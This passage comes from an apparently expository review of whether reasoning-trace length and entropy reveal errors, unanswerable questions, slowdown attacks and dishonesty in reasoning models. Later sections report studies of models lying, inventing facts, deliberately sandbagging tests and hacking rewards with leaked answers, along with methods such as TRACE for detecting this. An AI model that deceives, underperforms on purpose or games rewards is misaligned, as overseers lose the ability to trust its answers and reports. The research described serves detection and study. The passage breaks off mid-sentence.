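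To see how length alone affects uncertainty scores, they had Gemma 4 answer 24 short factual questions, such as the color of snow, without reasoning. They then inserted a count from 1 up to as high as 20,000 as the reasoning before each answer, and checked each time that the model still preferred that answer. The answer and its correctness therefore stayed fixed while the trace grew.

Padding the traces raised scores that add up uncertainty over the tokens and lowered scores that average it. For example, if a trace has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, adding 900 predictable tokens with an average entropy of 0.01 raises the total from 50 to 59 but lowers the average to 0.059. The mean version of DeepConf was diluted in the same way, so the padded traces looked more confident.

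Real traces rarely contain long counting sequences, but they do contain copied expressions and routine checks, which may also be easy to predict. These tokens can raise the average and make a long trace look more certain than it is, so averaging doesn't make a score independent of length. A total tends to make long traces look doubtful, as does a minimum such as DeepConf's.

Braun and colleagues computed a score from the model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning, and the padding affected this score much less. It measures how closely that activity matches the directions they had found in the model for words of doubt. Computing it requires access to the model's internals as well as its token probabilities.

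### Entropy and length in models that read images

*When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) compared entropy with length in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model that takes images as well as text. The two benchmarks were POPE, which asks whether an object appears in a photo, and HallusionBench, which uses illusions, edited images and charts. For questions the model answered "yes", Singal measured how well each signal separated false yeses from true ones.

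| Signal | POPE | HallusionBench | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average entropy of the trace | 0.647 | 0.764 | 0.786 |
| Trace length | 0.710 | 0.708 | 0.776 |

Length and entropy score nearly the same when the two benchmarks are combined, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Both combined scores are higher than the scores on either benchmark alone, probably in part because HallusionBench has both more false yeses and longer traces, so the signals also distinguish one benchmark from the other. The separate results are more informative. Length did better on POPE, and entropy did better on HallusionBench. The correlation between the two signals was 0.70 on POPE and 0.44 on HallusionBench, so entropy could add more information beyond length on HallusionBench, but Singal didn't adjust entropy for length.

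Entropy did have the practical advantage that its cutoff worked better on a new benchmark. Singal chose a cutoff for each measure on POPE and applied both unchanged to HallusionBench. The entropy cutoff kept 45.5% of answers, of which 91.0% were right, while the length cutoff kept only 23.2%, of which 88.7% were right. Typical lengths vary a lot between kinds of question, and average entropy seems to vary less.

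The entropy has to be measured on the trace because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time this model writes "yes" or "no". On POPE, the entropy of the answer itself scored 0.492, compared with 0.899 for a version of the model that answers without reasoning. Trace entropy also misses some errors, as it was lower for 11 of the 34 false yeses on POPE than for the typical true yes.

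### How much is left at equal length

The best evidence that token probabilities add information beyond length comes from Braun and colleagues' main experiment. They divided each model's answers on each benchmark into ten groups by length and computed the AUROC within each group. The table gives averages over the three models and four benchmarks.

| Score | All traces | Traces of similar length |
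| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace length | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average entropy | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| DeepConf, averaged over the trace | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Entropy of the most uncertain token | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Average entropy × internal doubt score | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Among traces of similar length, length loses nearly all its value as a signal, as expected, but average entropy loses almost none. The entropy of the single most uncertain token loses more, which fits Mallappa's point that extremes grow with length. For Magistral, average entropy did slightly better among traces of similar length (0.63) than among all traces (0.61). Dilution could explain this if Magistral's long wrong traces contain enough predictable text to lower their average entropy.

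These results seem to contradict the audit, in which average confidence was uninformative after adjusting for length. Model size could be part of the reason, and so could the tasks, since Braun and colleagues included factual and graduate-level questions as well as mathematics. Another important difference is that Mallappa compared attempts at the same problem, while Braun and colleagues compared answers to different questions. Two questions that both produce 3,000-token traces can differ in difficulty, and entropy may be higher on the harder one.

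*Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) provides some evidence that token probabilities add information beyond length when comparing attempts at the same problem. The researchers split 512 attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half, then chose an answer from each half using a method based on how confidence changes along the trace. For two models, this method beat a majority vote by 3.3 to 5.0 points in both halves. But lengths still vary within each half, so the split only partly controls for length.

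Average entropy is therefore worth recording alongside length when deciding which of many different questions to check by hand. Its AUROC is about 0.66 among traces of similar length. The one study that fully adjusts for length found at most a weak signal for choosing among attempts at one question, with an AUROC of around 0.55 to 0.60. Repeating that adjustment on a model the size of Gemma 4, with many attempts per question, would show whether the difference in AUROC comes from the model or from comparing different questions.

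## Do unfamiliar, unanswerable or tampered inputs change the trace?

The experiments so far mostly used questions that have a right answer and resemble the training data. Researchers call inputs unlike this data out-of-distribution, but people often use the label for different situations. A model trained on one type of maze might get another type, or it might get a familiar puzzle with far more pieces than usual. A question might leave out a fact needed to answer it. Someone might add text to a prompt to make the model waste computation.

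Unfamiliar, unanswerable, and tampered inputs could each lengthen a trace, but they call for different responses. A user could split an oversized puzzle into parts, supply the missing fact, or delete the added text. A warning is therefore more useful if it helps identify the cause.

### A new kind of problem

Outsiders can't see a commercial model's training data, so they can't easily tell what is unfamiliar to it. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, avoided this problem by training a small model, with about 380 million parameters, from scratch on only mazes. They used Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, to generate all 500,000 training mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

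The model also learned to write a trace before giving its path. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that gives each cell it might explore a score,

f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is an estimate of the steps left (here, the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal). A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest score and adds its neighbors to the list, until it reaches the goal. Each of these operations is one entry in the trace, so the length of the true A* trace is an exact measure of how much work the maze takes.

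On new Wilson mazes, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and its traces were longer when A* needed more operations. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), a longer paper from the same group, reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between trace length and the number of A* operations, but the ordinary correlation was only 0.40. A few extremely long traces could explain the gap, since they affect an ordinary correlation much more than a rank correlation.

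Both correlations fell to 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes, which have randomly placed walls and can contain loops. The model's trace length therefore gave essentially no information about how much work a maze required.

The model also did badly on grids with no obstacles between the start and the goal, finding a valid path in 5 of 100. In the paper's example of such a grid, the goal is four steps away and A* needs only 25 operations. On some of the easiest of these problems, the model kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

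Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it needs. Their results support the second claim better than the first. A correlation near zero shows that length stopped following difficulty, but not that unfamiliar mazes generally produce longer traces. They don't report how well length distinguishes Wilson mazes from Searchformer-style ones. According to *Beyond Semantics*, the model also solved none of the 1,000 Searchformer-style mazes, so the comparison is between mazes it mostly solves and a set on which it fails completely.

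The same model doesn't always fail on mazes from a new generator. It solved 83% of mazes from Kruskal's algorithm, which also avoids loops, slightly more than its share of Wilson mazes. It solved 54% of mazes from a third loop-free method, which favors long corridors.

*Beyond Semantics* gives another reason not to equate trace length with effort. The researchers trained a model on shuffled traces, pairing each maze with the record of a search through an unrelated one. This model solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained without traces. The traces helped even though they never described a valid search of the maze being solved. The result shows that trace length doesn't always reflect useful work, but these small models imitate a fixed format, so it doesn't show that the same is true of large reasoning models.

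For larger models, the closest evidence comes from comparing benchmarks. Althoubi compared each signal's AUROC on MATH-500 with its AUROC on the other four benchmarks pooled together, and calls length "the least portable signal we measure". Length's AUROC was between 0.079 and 0.220 lower on the other four, and length was the only signal examined that got worse in all eight models. Agreement among repeated attempts got worse in seven, while a score based on the probability of the output improved in six.

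That may overstate the effect of unfamiliarity. Althoubi describes length as fitted on MATH-500, but ranking answers by length involves no fitting. The loss means only that length ranks answers less well on the other four benchmarks. About three-quarters of the problems in those benchmarks are multiple choice, where length was already a weaker signal, and the rest are competition mathematics, where it was stronger. The loss therefore mixes the effect of a change in subject with the effect of a change in answer format, and nobody knows which problems were unfamiliar to the models.

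Signals can carry over better when the change is smaller. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, at successive points in the trace. It then trained a classifier on the resulting curves for six of the seven categories in the MATH dataset and tested it on the seventh. The paper reports that the features carried over to the new category, and also across safety datasets. Moving between branches of mathematics is an easier test than moving from open-ended mathematics to multiple-choice science.

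### A harder problem of a familiar kind

The maze models also failed more often on harder mazes of the type they had trained on. A model trained on 50,000 Wilson mazes within a limited range of difficulty solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, 35.0% of those just beyond it and 16.2% of the next harder group.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of how reasoning models respond to increasing difficulty. It tested models on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one, Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

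The tests covered five reasoning setups: DeepSeek-R1, a 32B model distilled from it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3-mini at medium and high effort. Traces grew longer as the puzzles got bigger, then began to shorten near the size at which accuracy collapsed to almost zero, even though the models were mostly far below their output limits. Traces shortened most in o3-mini and least in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

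Trace length is harder to use as a warning if it rises with difficulty and then falls. For example, a model might write 6,000 tokens for a five-disk puzzle that it solves easily, 15,000 for an eight-disk puzzle that it sometimes solves, and 6,000 for a twelve-disk puzzle that it never solves. Flagging the longest traces would catch the eight-disk attempts but miss the twelve-disk ones.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argues that the experiment's design caused much of the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 13 disks takes more than 80,000 tokens, over the 64,000-token limit. Models also sometimes stopped on purpose, and in one replication a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models did well on 15 disks in under 5,000 tokens, though there were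 few trials.

Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who can be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot all cross if the boat holds only three people. The original River Crossing curves therefore combined results from harder puzzles with results from unsolvable ones.

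In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but the collapse remained. It began at seven or eight disks, where a solution takes only 127 or 255 moves. The first wrong move in an eight-disk attempt typically came after about 40 moves. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the token limit, but argues that they may stop early because they misestimate how much they can write. If so, a shorter trace could reflect the length of the answer rather than the difficulty of finding it.

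In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no single answer had to be long. Tokens per request still rose with the number of disks while the model could solve the puzzle, then fell once it no longer could, at around eight disks. The researchers interpret the fall as implicit recognition that the task was infeasible. The token counts alone can't establish that, because a model that confidently applies a wrong pattern would also write less.

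The fall in token use also depended on the setup. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves, they often moved disks back and forth without finishing, and token use stayed high. The same kind of failure came with short reasoning in one setup and long reasoning in the other.

Puzzle size was also a poor guide to difficulty. Among solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, using few tokens. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often on puzzles with only four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where the rules leave very few workable moves.

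Other work finds that traces usually get longer on harder problems, with no clear drop on the hardest ones. *OckBench* (2025) compared token counts with pass rates across nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models. Token use generally rose as the pass rate fell, and on problems the models rarely solved, it varied a lot and was often large. The drop may be absent because these were ordinary benchmark problems rather than a single puzzle scaled up until every model failed.

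*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that token counts can track difficulty even among arithmetic problems of the same kind. It compared the token counts of two OpenAI open-weight models with people's response times on easier and harder versions of these problems. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, followed the human pattern more closely. On problems written in digits, it used significantly more tokens when a calculation required carrying, at all three effort settings. The smaller model didn't do this consistently.

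More steps don't always lead to collapse either. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), sixteen open-weight models followed chains of simple "if A, then B" statements, and most were still accurate at 128 steps. The puzzle sizes at which the 2025 models failed are therefore not general limits. When a problem is too hard, the same model can produce a longer or a shorter trace, which matters when using length as a signal.

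### Questions with no answer

A question can be easy to read and on a familiar topic but still impossible to answer. Fan, Li and colleagues built four sets of such questions for *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025). One set contained formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). Another combined the facts of one word problem with the question from another, such as a story about cookies that ended with a question about pencils. For the other two sets, the researchers removed a necessary fact from answerable questions in GSM8K and MATH-500.

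The last method gives the cleanest comparison, because each faulty question has a sound original. The table shows results for the 582 questions from GSM8K. GPT-4o marked a response as "abstained" if the model pointed out the missing fact and either declined to answer or asked for more information.

| Model | Average tokens, sound question | Average tokens, fact removed | Abstained when fact removed |
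| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

The four reasoning models in the table wrote 2.4 to 4.4 times as much when a fact was missing, while the two ordinary models wrote slightly less. The extra text mostly didn't lead the reasoning models to say the question was faulty. Only o1, which had the shortest responses of the four, abstained more often than the ordinary models.

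The increase varied more between models on the 58 altered questions from MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1 went from an average of 3,200 tokens to 7,268, but OpenAI's o1-mini went only from 1,913 to 2,193. The models also abstained less often on these questions (3.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 30.8% for o1), probably because noticing that something is missing requires some mathematics.

Fan and colleagues had GPT-4o read the traces for the GSM8K questions step by step and mark where they first expressed doubt that the question was solvable. DeepSeek-R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5% of its traces, on average at about the second step. It then reconsidered the wording, guessed what the user meant, and in most cases gave an answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to express this by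 abstaining.

Training probably contributes to this. Reinforcement learning on problems that all have answers doesn't reward a model for reporting that an answer is missing. Fan and colleagues also found that a model can easily pick up the habit from another model's responses. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to the undefined formulas, it wrote longer responses to GSM8K questions and abstained less. A new gap in length also appeared between its responses to faulty and sound questions.

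*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention on a much wider range of questions, using 20 datasets that include false premises, outdated information, and questions whose answers nobody knows. Across 20 models, reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, and the decline extended to mathematics and science. A user therefore can't assume that a reasoning model will abstain when a question is unanswerable, even if its trace is very long.

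Abstention is still a useful signal when it occurs. The reasoning models in the table abstained on at most 1.4% of the sound GSM8K questions, so they rarely said a fact was missing when none was. However, they failed to abstain on most of the faulty questions.

Hedges may be a more specific sign of a faulty question than length. DeepSeek-R1 used words such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" an average of 4.3 times per sound GSM8K question and 44.7 times per faulty one. Its responses to faulty questions were only 2.6 times as long, so hedges became about four times as frequent relative to length. It is unknown whether they are as frequent on difficult but sound questions. The same is unknown for the early doubts about solvability, which Fan and colleagues measured only on faulty questions.

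### Text added to waste computation

A trace can also become longer because someone altered the prompt. Fan and colleagues cite a "slowdown attack" demonstrated by Kumar and colleagues, in which changes to the input make a model reason for much longer than necessary. The attacker aims to add cost or delay, and the final answer may not change. The added text might be in a web page or document that the model reads along with the user's question.

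In this situation, a long trace is weak evidence that the answer is wrong, but it might be good evidence that the input was tampered with. A service that treats length as a sign of error could discard correct answers, and one that allows more reasoning when traces are long would let the attack use more compute.

Irrelevant text can also lengthen reasoning without any attacker, as in Gema and colleagues' fruit-counting questions, although there the extra reasoning also led to wrong answers. Running the question again without the suspect passage could help locate the cause. If the trace becomes much shorter and the answer stays the same, the passage was probably responsible, though this doesn't show whether anyone put it there on purpose.

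### Telling the causes apart

An unusual trace length reveals little about its cause. In Fan and colleagues' data, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,246 tokens on grade-school questions with a missing fact and 3,200 on sound competition questions, so someone who sees only a count of about 3,200 can't tell a faulty easy question from a hard one. Knowing the type of question helps, because 3,200 tokens is far above this model's average for sound grade-school problems. But when a question is unfamiliar, the user has no normal length to compare it with.

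No published study appears to test trace length directly as a detector of unfamiliar inputs. A fair test would have to use familiar and unfamiliar problems that the model solves equally often. Otherwise, length could score well just by separating easy problems from hard ones. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapting methods for spotting unusual inputs to find wrong answers in reasoning tasks.

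The nearest evidence concerns the length of the input, not of the trace. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested detectors that use a small model's internal activity as it reads a text to identify out-of-distribution inputs, meaning texts from a different group than the reference texts, such as spam among ordinary text messages. One detector had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, but only 0.530 when Saghir compared texts of similar length. On prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the same matching lowered its AUROC from 0.836 to 0.455. Most of its apparent skill had come from length differences between the groups. Saghir's own distance score still had an AUROC of 0.848 on spam after matching.

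The same score ranked hate speech backward. It summarizes each text with nine numbers and measures how far they are from the average for normal texts, assuming that unusual texts will be farther away. Hate speech tended to be slightly closer, which gave an AUROC of 0.444. A classifier trained on labeled examples got 0.644 from the same nine numbers, so they did contain some information about hate speech.

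A group's average squared distance from the reference has two parts:

average squared distance = (distance of the group's center)² + spread around that center.

Suppose normal texts have a spread of 9, meaning their average squared distance from their own center is 9. Unusual texts have a spread of 5 around a different center, whose squared distance from the normal center is 2. The unusual texts' average squared distance from the normal center is then 2 + 5 = 7, so by this measure they look more normal than the normal texts do. Saghir found this combination of a more distant center and a tighter spread in the hate speech data.

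Trace length could fail in the same way. A detector that flags unusually long or short traces works only if unfamiliar inputs produce such traces. If a model responds to a strange problem with a routine attempt of medium length, as some did on puzzles far beyond their ability, the detector won't flag it.

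## Do dishonest answers come with longer or shorter reasoning?

A model that gives a false answer on purpose may produce a longer reasoning trace, because it has to find the true answer, reject it and choose a plausible falsehood. But a model that invents a fact instead of searching for one, or claims to have made a check it never made, is skipping work, so its trace could be shorter than an honest one.

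People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth. In *Lying takes time* (2017), Crombez and colleagues combined 114 studies with 3,307 participants and found a difference of about one standard deviation, although it varied widely between studies and people could learn to disguise it.

The studies of language models define dishonesty in several ways. Some count any false answer that contradicts what the model had worked out, while others count advice to deceive someone or an explanation that leaves out the real reason for an answer. None of these definitions requires the model to have human-like intentions.

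### Models playing a liar

The most direct test is to tell a model to lie and measure how many tokens it spends reasoning. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (Morales, Dominik and colleagues, 2026) tested three reasoning models on 210 four-option questions. The models had to play a truth-teller, a liar who always says what is false, or a "bullshitter" who answers without regard for the truth. They gave wrong answers 96% to 98% of the time as liars and almost never as truth-tellers. Their reasoning traces were shorter when they played the truth-teller, by the amounts shown in the table.

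| Model | Compared with the liar | Compared with the bullshitter | Bullshitter's answers that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10% shorter | 9% shorter | 12% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 51% shorter | 52% shorter | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68% shorter | 75% shorter | 41% |

The Gemma figures understate the difference because they exclude responses with no reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning in 28% of its truth-teller responses but 6% of its liar responses.

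Some of the liars' traces show the extra work that the first prediction describes. In these traces, the model identifies the right option, rules it out, and then deliberates over which of the three wrong options to pick. People show a similar effect. In *Telling Lies*, Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013) found that lying added more time when people had several lies to choose from than when they had only one.

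But the models also used tokens to work out what their role required, and Qwen sometimes considered whether the prompt was a test of its safety training. The bullshitter results suggest that this kind of reasoning accounts for a good deal of the length. Morales and colleagues had expected short traces in that role, since a model that doesn't care about the truth has no need to work it out, but the traces were about as long as the liar's, or longer.

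In gpt-oss-120b, 76% of the bullshitter's answers were right, yet its typical trace was twice as long as the truth-teller's. If the traces for right answers had been as long as the truth-teller's, those for wrong answers would have had to be about 20 times as long to produce that average. The model almost certainly wrote more even when it answered correctly, so the odd instruction probably accounts for much of the extra length. A useful control would be an equally awkward instruction that involves no falsehood, such as giving the letter after the right option's letter.

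Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, avoided the problem by never asking models to lie. Their models played simple two-player games in which each side picks A or B. In the standard version, the model made its choice and then sent the other player a message, so it could choose A and write that it had chosen B. All four reasoning models whose traces the researchers examined wrote significantly more words when they misrepresented their choice.

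This is better evidence that deception without instructions can come with longer reasoning. However, many models deceived more often in a competitive game than in one where every payoff was zero, and a competitive game also gives a model more to work out. Separating the effects of deception and strategy would require comparing reasoning traces from the same game. After adjusting for trace length, the researchers did not find that words such as "mislead" and "trick" were consistently more frequent before deception.

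### More reasoning, more honest advice

Making a model reason longer can also make it more honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, a Google DeepMind study, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The model had to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option. It either answered immediately or was told to reason first, for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no stated length.

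The models favored honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and less often as honesty required a larger sacrifice. Reasoning first made honest advice more likely in models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but changing its reasoning level made almost no difference. In the human studies that Yuan and colleagues cite, people tended to be less honest when they had time to deliberate.

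The researchers chose the budgets, so they showed that a longer budget can change the answer, but not that honest and dishonest traces differ in length under the same budget. The result therefore doesn't mean that a short trace is a sign of dishonesty.

Yuan and colleagues also cut traces short after every sentence and forced the model to answer, a method called early answering. They measured how many sentences in a row the model kept to the same choice. If the forced answers were honest three times, deceptive once and then honest twice, the trace would have honest stretches of three and two sentences and a deceptive stretch of one.

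Deceptive stretches of reasoning were shorter than honest ones, and traces that ended in deception switched between the two more often. The models also took longer to settle on a deceptive answer than on an honest one, so a trace can be long overall even if its deceptive stretches are short. This analysis covers only dilemmas on which reasoning changed the model's immediate answer, and equal numbers changed in each direction.

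The researchers conclude that deceptive answers are less stable because they occupy smaller regions of the model's internal space. Further evidence comes from rewording the dilemmas, sampling new traces and adding noise to the model's internal activity, each of which reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

But some of this would happen with any answer that a model gives less often. If a model recommends honesty in 80% of its runs on a dilemma, a new run will reverse a deceptive answer 80% of the time and an honest answer only 20% of the time. This objection applies less to the early-answering result because the researchers balanced the two outcomes.

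They also tested whether the reasoning text can be used to predict the model's recommendation. Gemini 3 Flash read traces from Gemma 3 27B, cut off just before the decision, and predicted the recommendation. It was right about 97% of the time when Gemma went on to recommend honesty but only about 53% when Gemma recommended deception, which the paper describes as no better than chance.

The text is more informative than that description suggests. The rater predicted deception for about 53% of the deceptive traces but only 3% of the honest ones. The sample contained equal numbers of each, so the rater's predictions of deception were right about 95% of the time. But it missed nearly half of the deceptive traces, many of which read like balanced lists of pros and cons that could have ended either way.

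Raters also did worse on deceptive traces from two other models, but the gap was smaller. They scored 99% on honest traces and 81% on deceptive ones for Qwen3 30B, and 93% and 73% for Olmo 3 7B. These traces were harder to cut cleanly, so many of them probably revealed the decision.

The study measures whether a model recommends deception, such as accepting undeserved praise, not whether it deceives the person it is talking to. Most of the models in the main experiments had no dedicated reasoning training, so the results may not apply to reasoning models.

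### Invented links and missed links

The clearest case of dishonest-looking answers with shorter reasoning traces comes from a puzzle in which a model can invent the fact it needs. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave models a shuffled list of who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. In the "broken" version, one link is missing, so the answer is no. They then asked a follow-up question about a chain half as long that depends on the same missing link.

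The prompt gives the model no reason to lie. If the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, Wu and colleagues treat this as partial evidence of deception, since the model could detect that the link was missing. They also check whether the model tends consistently to invent links or to overlook them.

In one example with 80 people, Qwen3-235B placed an invented link in a list of real ones and marked it "given". Its reasoning trace was 3,130 characters long, compared with 19,033 for the easier follow-up, which it got right. The model didn't mention any intention to deceive in either trace.

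The table shows the average trace length in characters for this model. A pair is "inconsistent" if the model got the first question wrong and the follow-up right.

| People in the puzzle | First question, all answers | First question, inconsistent pairs | Follow-up, inconsistent pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6,265 | 3,168 | 4,395 |
| 20 | 18,445 | 13,288 | 17,170 |
| 40 | 29,337 | 6,484 | 24,865 |
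| 80 | 35,813 | 15,186 | 29,084 |

Wu and colleagues emphasize that the follow-up traces are longer even though the question is easier. The comparison with all first answers is more informative because it keeps puzzle size fixed, and it shows that the traces behind inconsistent answers were 28% to 78% shorter than average.

The effect was much weaker when the question asked whether one person *cannot* contact another. In inconsistent pairs, traces for the first question were then only 3% to 19% shorter than average. With 40 people, the follow-up trace was slightly shorter than the first (22,716 characters against 24,856), although the paper states that the pattern holds at every size.

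Carelessness could produce the same result as deception. A model that skims a list of 80 names may assume a link is there, then notice it is missing when the question covers fewer people. The short traces are good evidence that the model skipped part of the search, but they don't show that it knew the first answer was false.

Qwen3-30B sometimes made the opposite error, which Wu and colleagues call concealment, and answered that no connection existed when the chain was complete. On puzzles with 20 or more people, its traces for these wrong answers were 15% to 100% longer than those for right ones. With 80 people, the traces for wrong answers mentioned only about 72% of the names, compared with 95% for right ones, and in one example the model wrote that it had checked every path.

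A failed search explains this at least as well, since a model that hasn't found the chain may keep looking. With 20 people, the traces behind wrong answers mentioned every name and were still 75% to 89% longer, so the model can't have reached those answers by leaving people out.

The paper is inconsistent about whether deception makes reasoning longer or shorter. It describes invented links as a shortcut, but says this fits the psychological finding that deception takes more effort. It later cites both sets of lengths as evidence that deceptive responses require more reasoning. The measurements support that claim only for the missed links.

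### Hints that the answer leaves out

A model can also mislead by leaving something out of its answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open-weight reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer key. The analysis covers the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong option the hint pointed to.

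Young searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%.

Trace length hardly differed between responses where only the trace mentioned the hint (median 4,276 tokens) and those where the answer mentioned it too (4,832). The reported effect size is equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.53, and a comparison within each model showed no significant difference. About 6.5% of responses hit an output limit, which makes the comparison less reliable for the longest traces.

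The lack of a difference in reasoning length makes sense because the omission happens after the trace has ended. A model can reason about a leaked answer key in the same way whether or not its answer mentions the key. Many of the answers that left out the hint were a single letter, so the format may explain the omission better than any attempt to hide the hint.

Other answers were more misleading. On a question about urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 followed the hint and then gave a medical explanation that did not appear in its trace. A reader can detect this by comparing the answer with the trace, but not by counting tokens.

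The trace itself can also omit a hint. Morales and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues, which found that traces were longer when they left out an influence on the answer than when they disclosed it. So the relationship between omission and length may depend on where the omission occurs.

### Failing a test on purpose

Sandbagging, a form of dishonesty in which a model deliberately underperforms, can take either more work or less than answering honestly. A model that deliberately avoids the right answer has to find it first. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o-mini's prompt said that right answers would lead to the loss of its arithmetic abilities. The model correctly calculated 385 + 898 = 1283, wrote that it had to choose a wrong answer, and picked 1265.

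Someone who deliberately avoids the right answers on a multiple-choice test should score below chance, lower than someone who is just guessing. Psychologists use this to detect people who fake memory problems. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) looked for below-chance scores in small language models told to underperform, but found that the models favored certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers.

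*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) follows up on this result. In the earlier pilot, Llama-3-8B put 58% of its answers on options E and F when told to underperform. A model can default to certain letters without solving the question. If reasoning models use the same shortcut, their traces could be shorter when they underperform, whereas GPT-4o-mini's strategy would add at least one step to an honest solution.

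### Why length is a poor lie detector

Most of these comparisons depend on information that a user doesn't have. Morales and colleagues could compare a lie with the same model's truthful answers to the same question. Qwen3.5-9B's lies took about three times as many tokens as its truthful answers, but someone who sees only one trace doesn't know how long the truthful one would have been. A missing fact in a grade-school problem can also cause a similar increase, so an increase of that size isn't specific to lying. Morales and colleagues did not test whether token counts can identify individual lies.

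The gap could also shrink on hard questions, where honest answers already need long traces. People show a loosely similar pattern. *Taxing the Brain to Uncover Lying?* (2018), a meta-analysis, found that extra mental load reduced the time difference between lies and truths because it slowed truthful answers.

Different kinds of dishonesty can also have opposite effects on length that cancel out. Suppose half of a model's dishonest answers have longer traces than every honest answer, and the other half have shorter ones. Length would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 even though every dishonest trace was unusually long or short. Flagging both extremes would work in this artificial case, but in practice it would also flag easy questions with short traces and honest mistakes with long ones.

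## Can too little effort reveal reward hacking?

A model that earns its reward through a loophole skips the work of solving the problem, but its reasoning trace isn't necessarily shorter. When training rewards only the final answer, a model that finds a leaked answer gets no extra reward for leaving out the reasoning steps it has already learned to write.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, give an example in which a small model had to count the irregular triangles formed by the corners of a cube. The correct answer, 24, appeared just before the question and looked like a problem number. The model reached a different result, appeared to correct itself, and answered 24. Without the number, it answered 48. The trace read like an ordinary solution, with no mention of the leaked answer. The researchers call this implicit reward hacking.

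Counting tokens wouldn't expose this. A better test is to measure how much of the trace the model needed before it could give the rewarded answer.

### Cutting the trace short

Wang and colleagues measure this with TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), a form of early answering. They cut a finished trace at several points and, after each cut, add markers that end the reasoning and force the model to answer. For math, they sample five answers at each cut, grade them with the checker used in training, and average the rewards. For code, they generate one program and use the share of tests it passes as the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the trace kept.

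Suppose the cuts come at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the trace, and two models earn these average rewards:

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Honest model | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |

With five evenly spaced points, joining the points by straight lines gives

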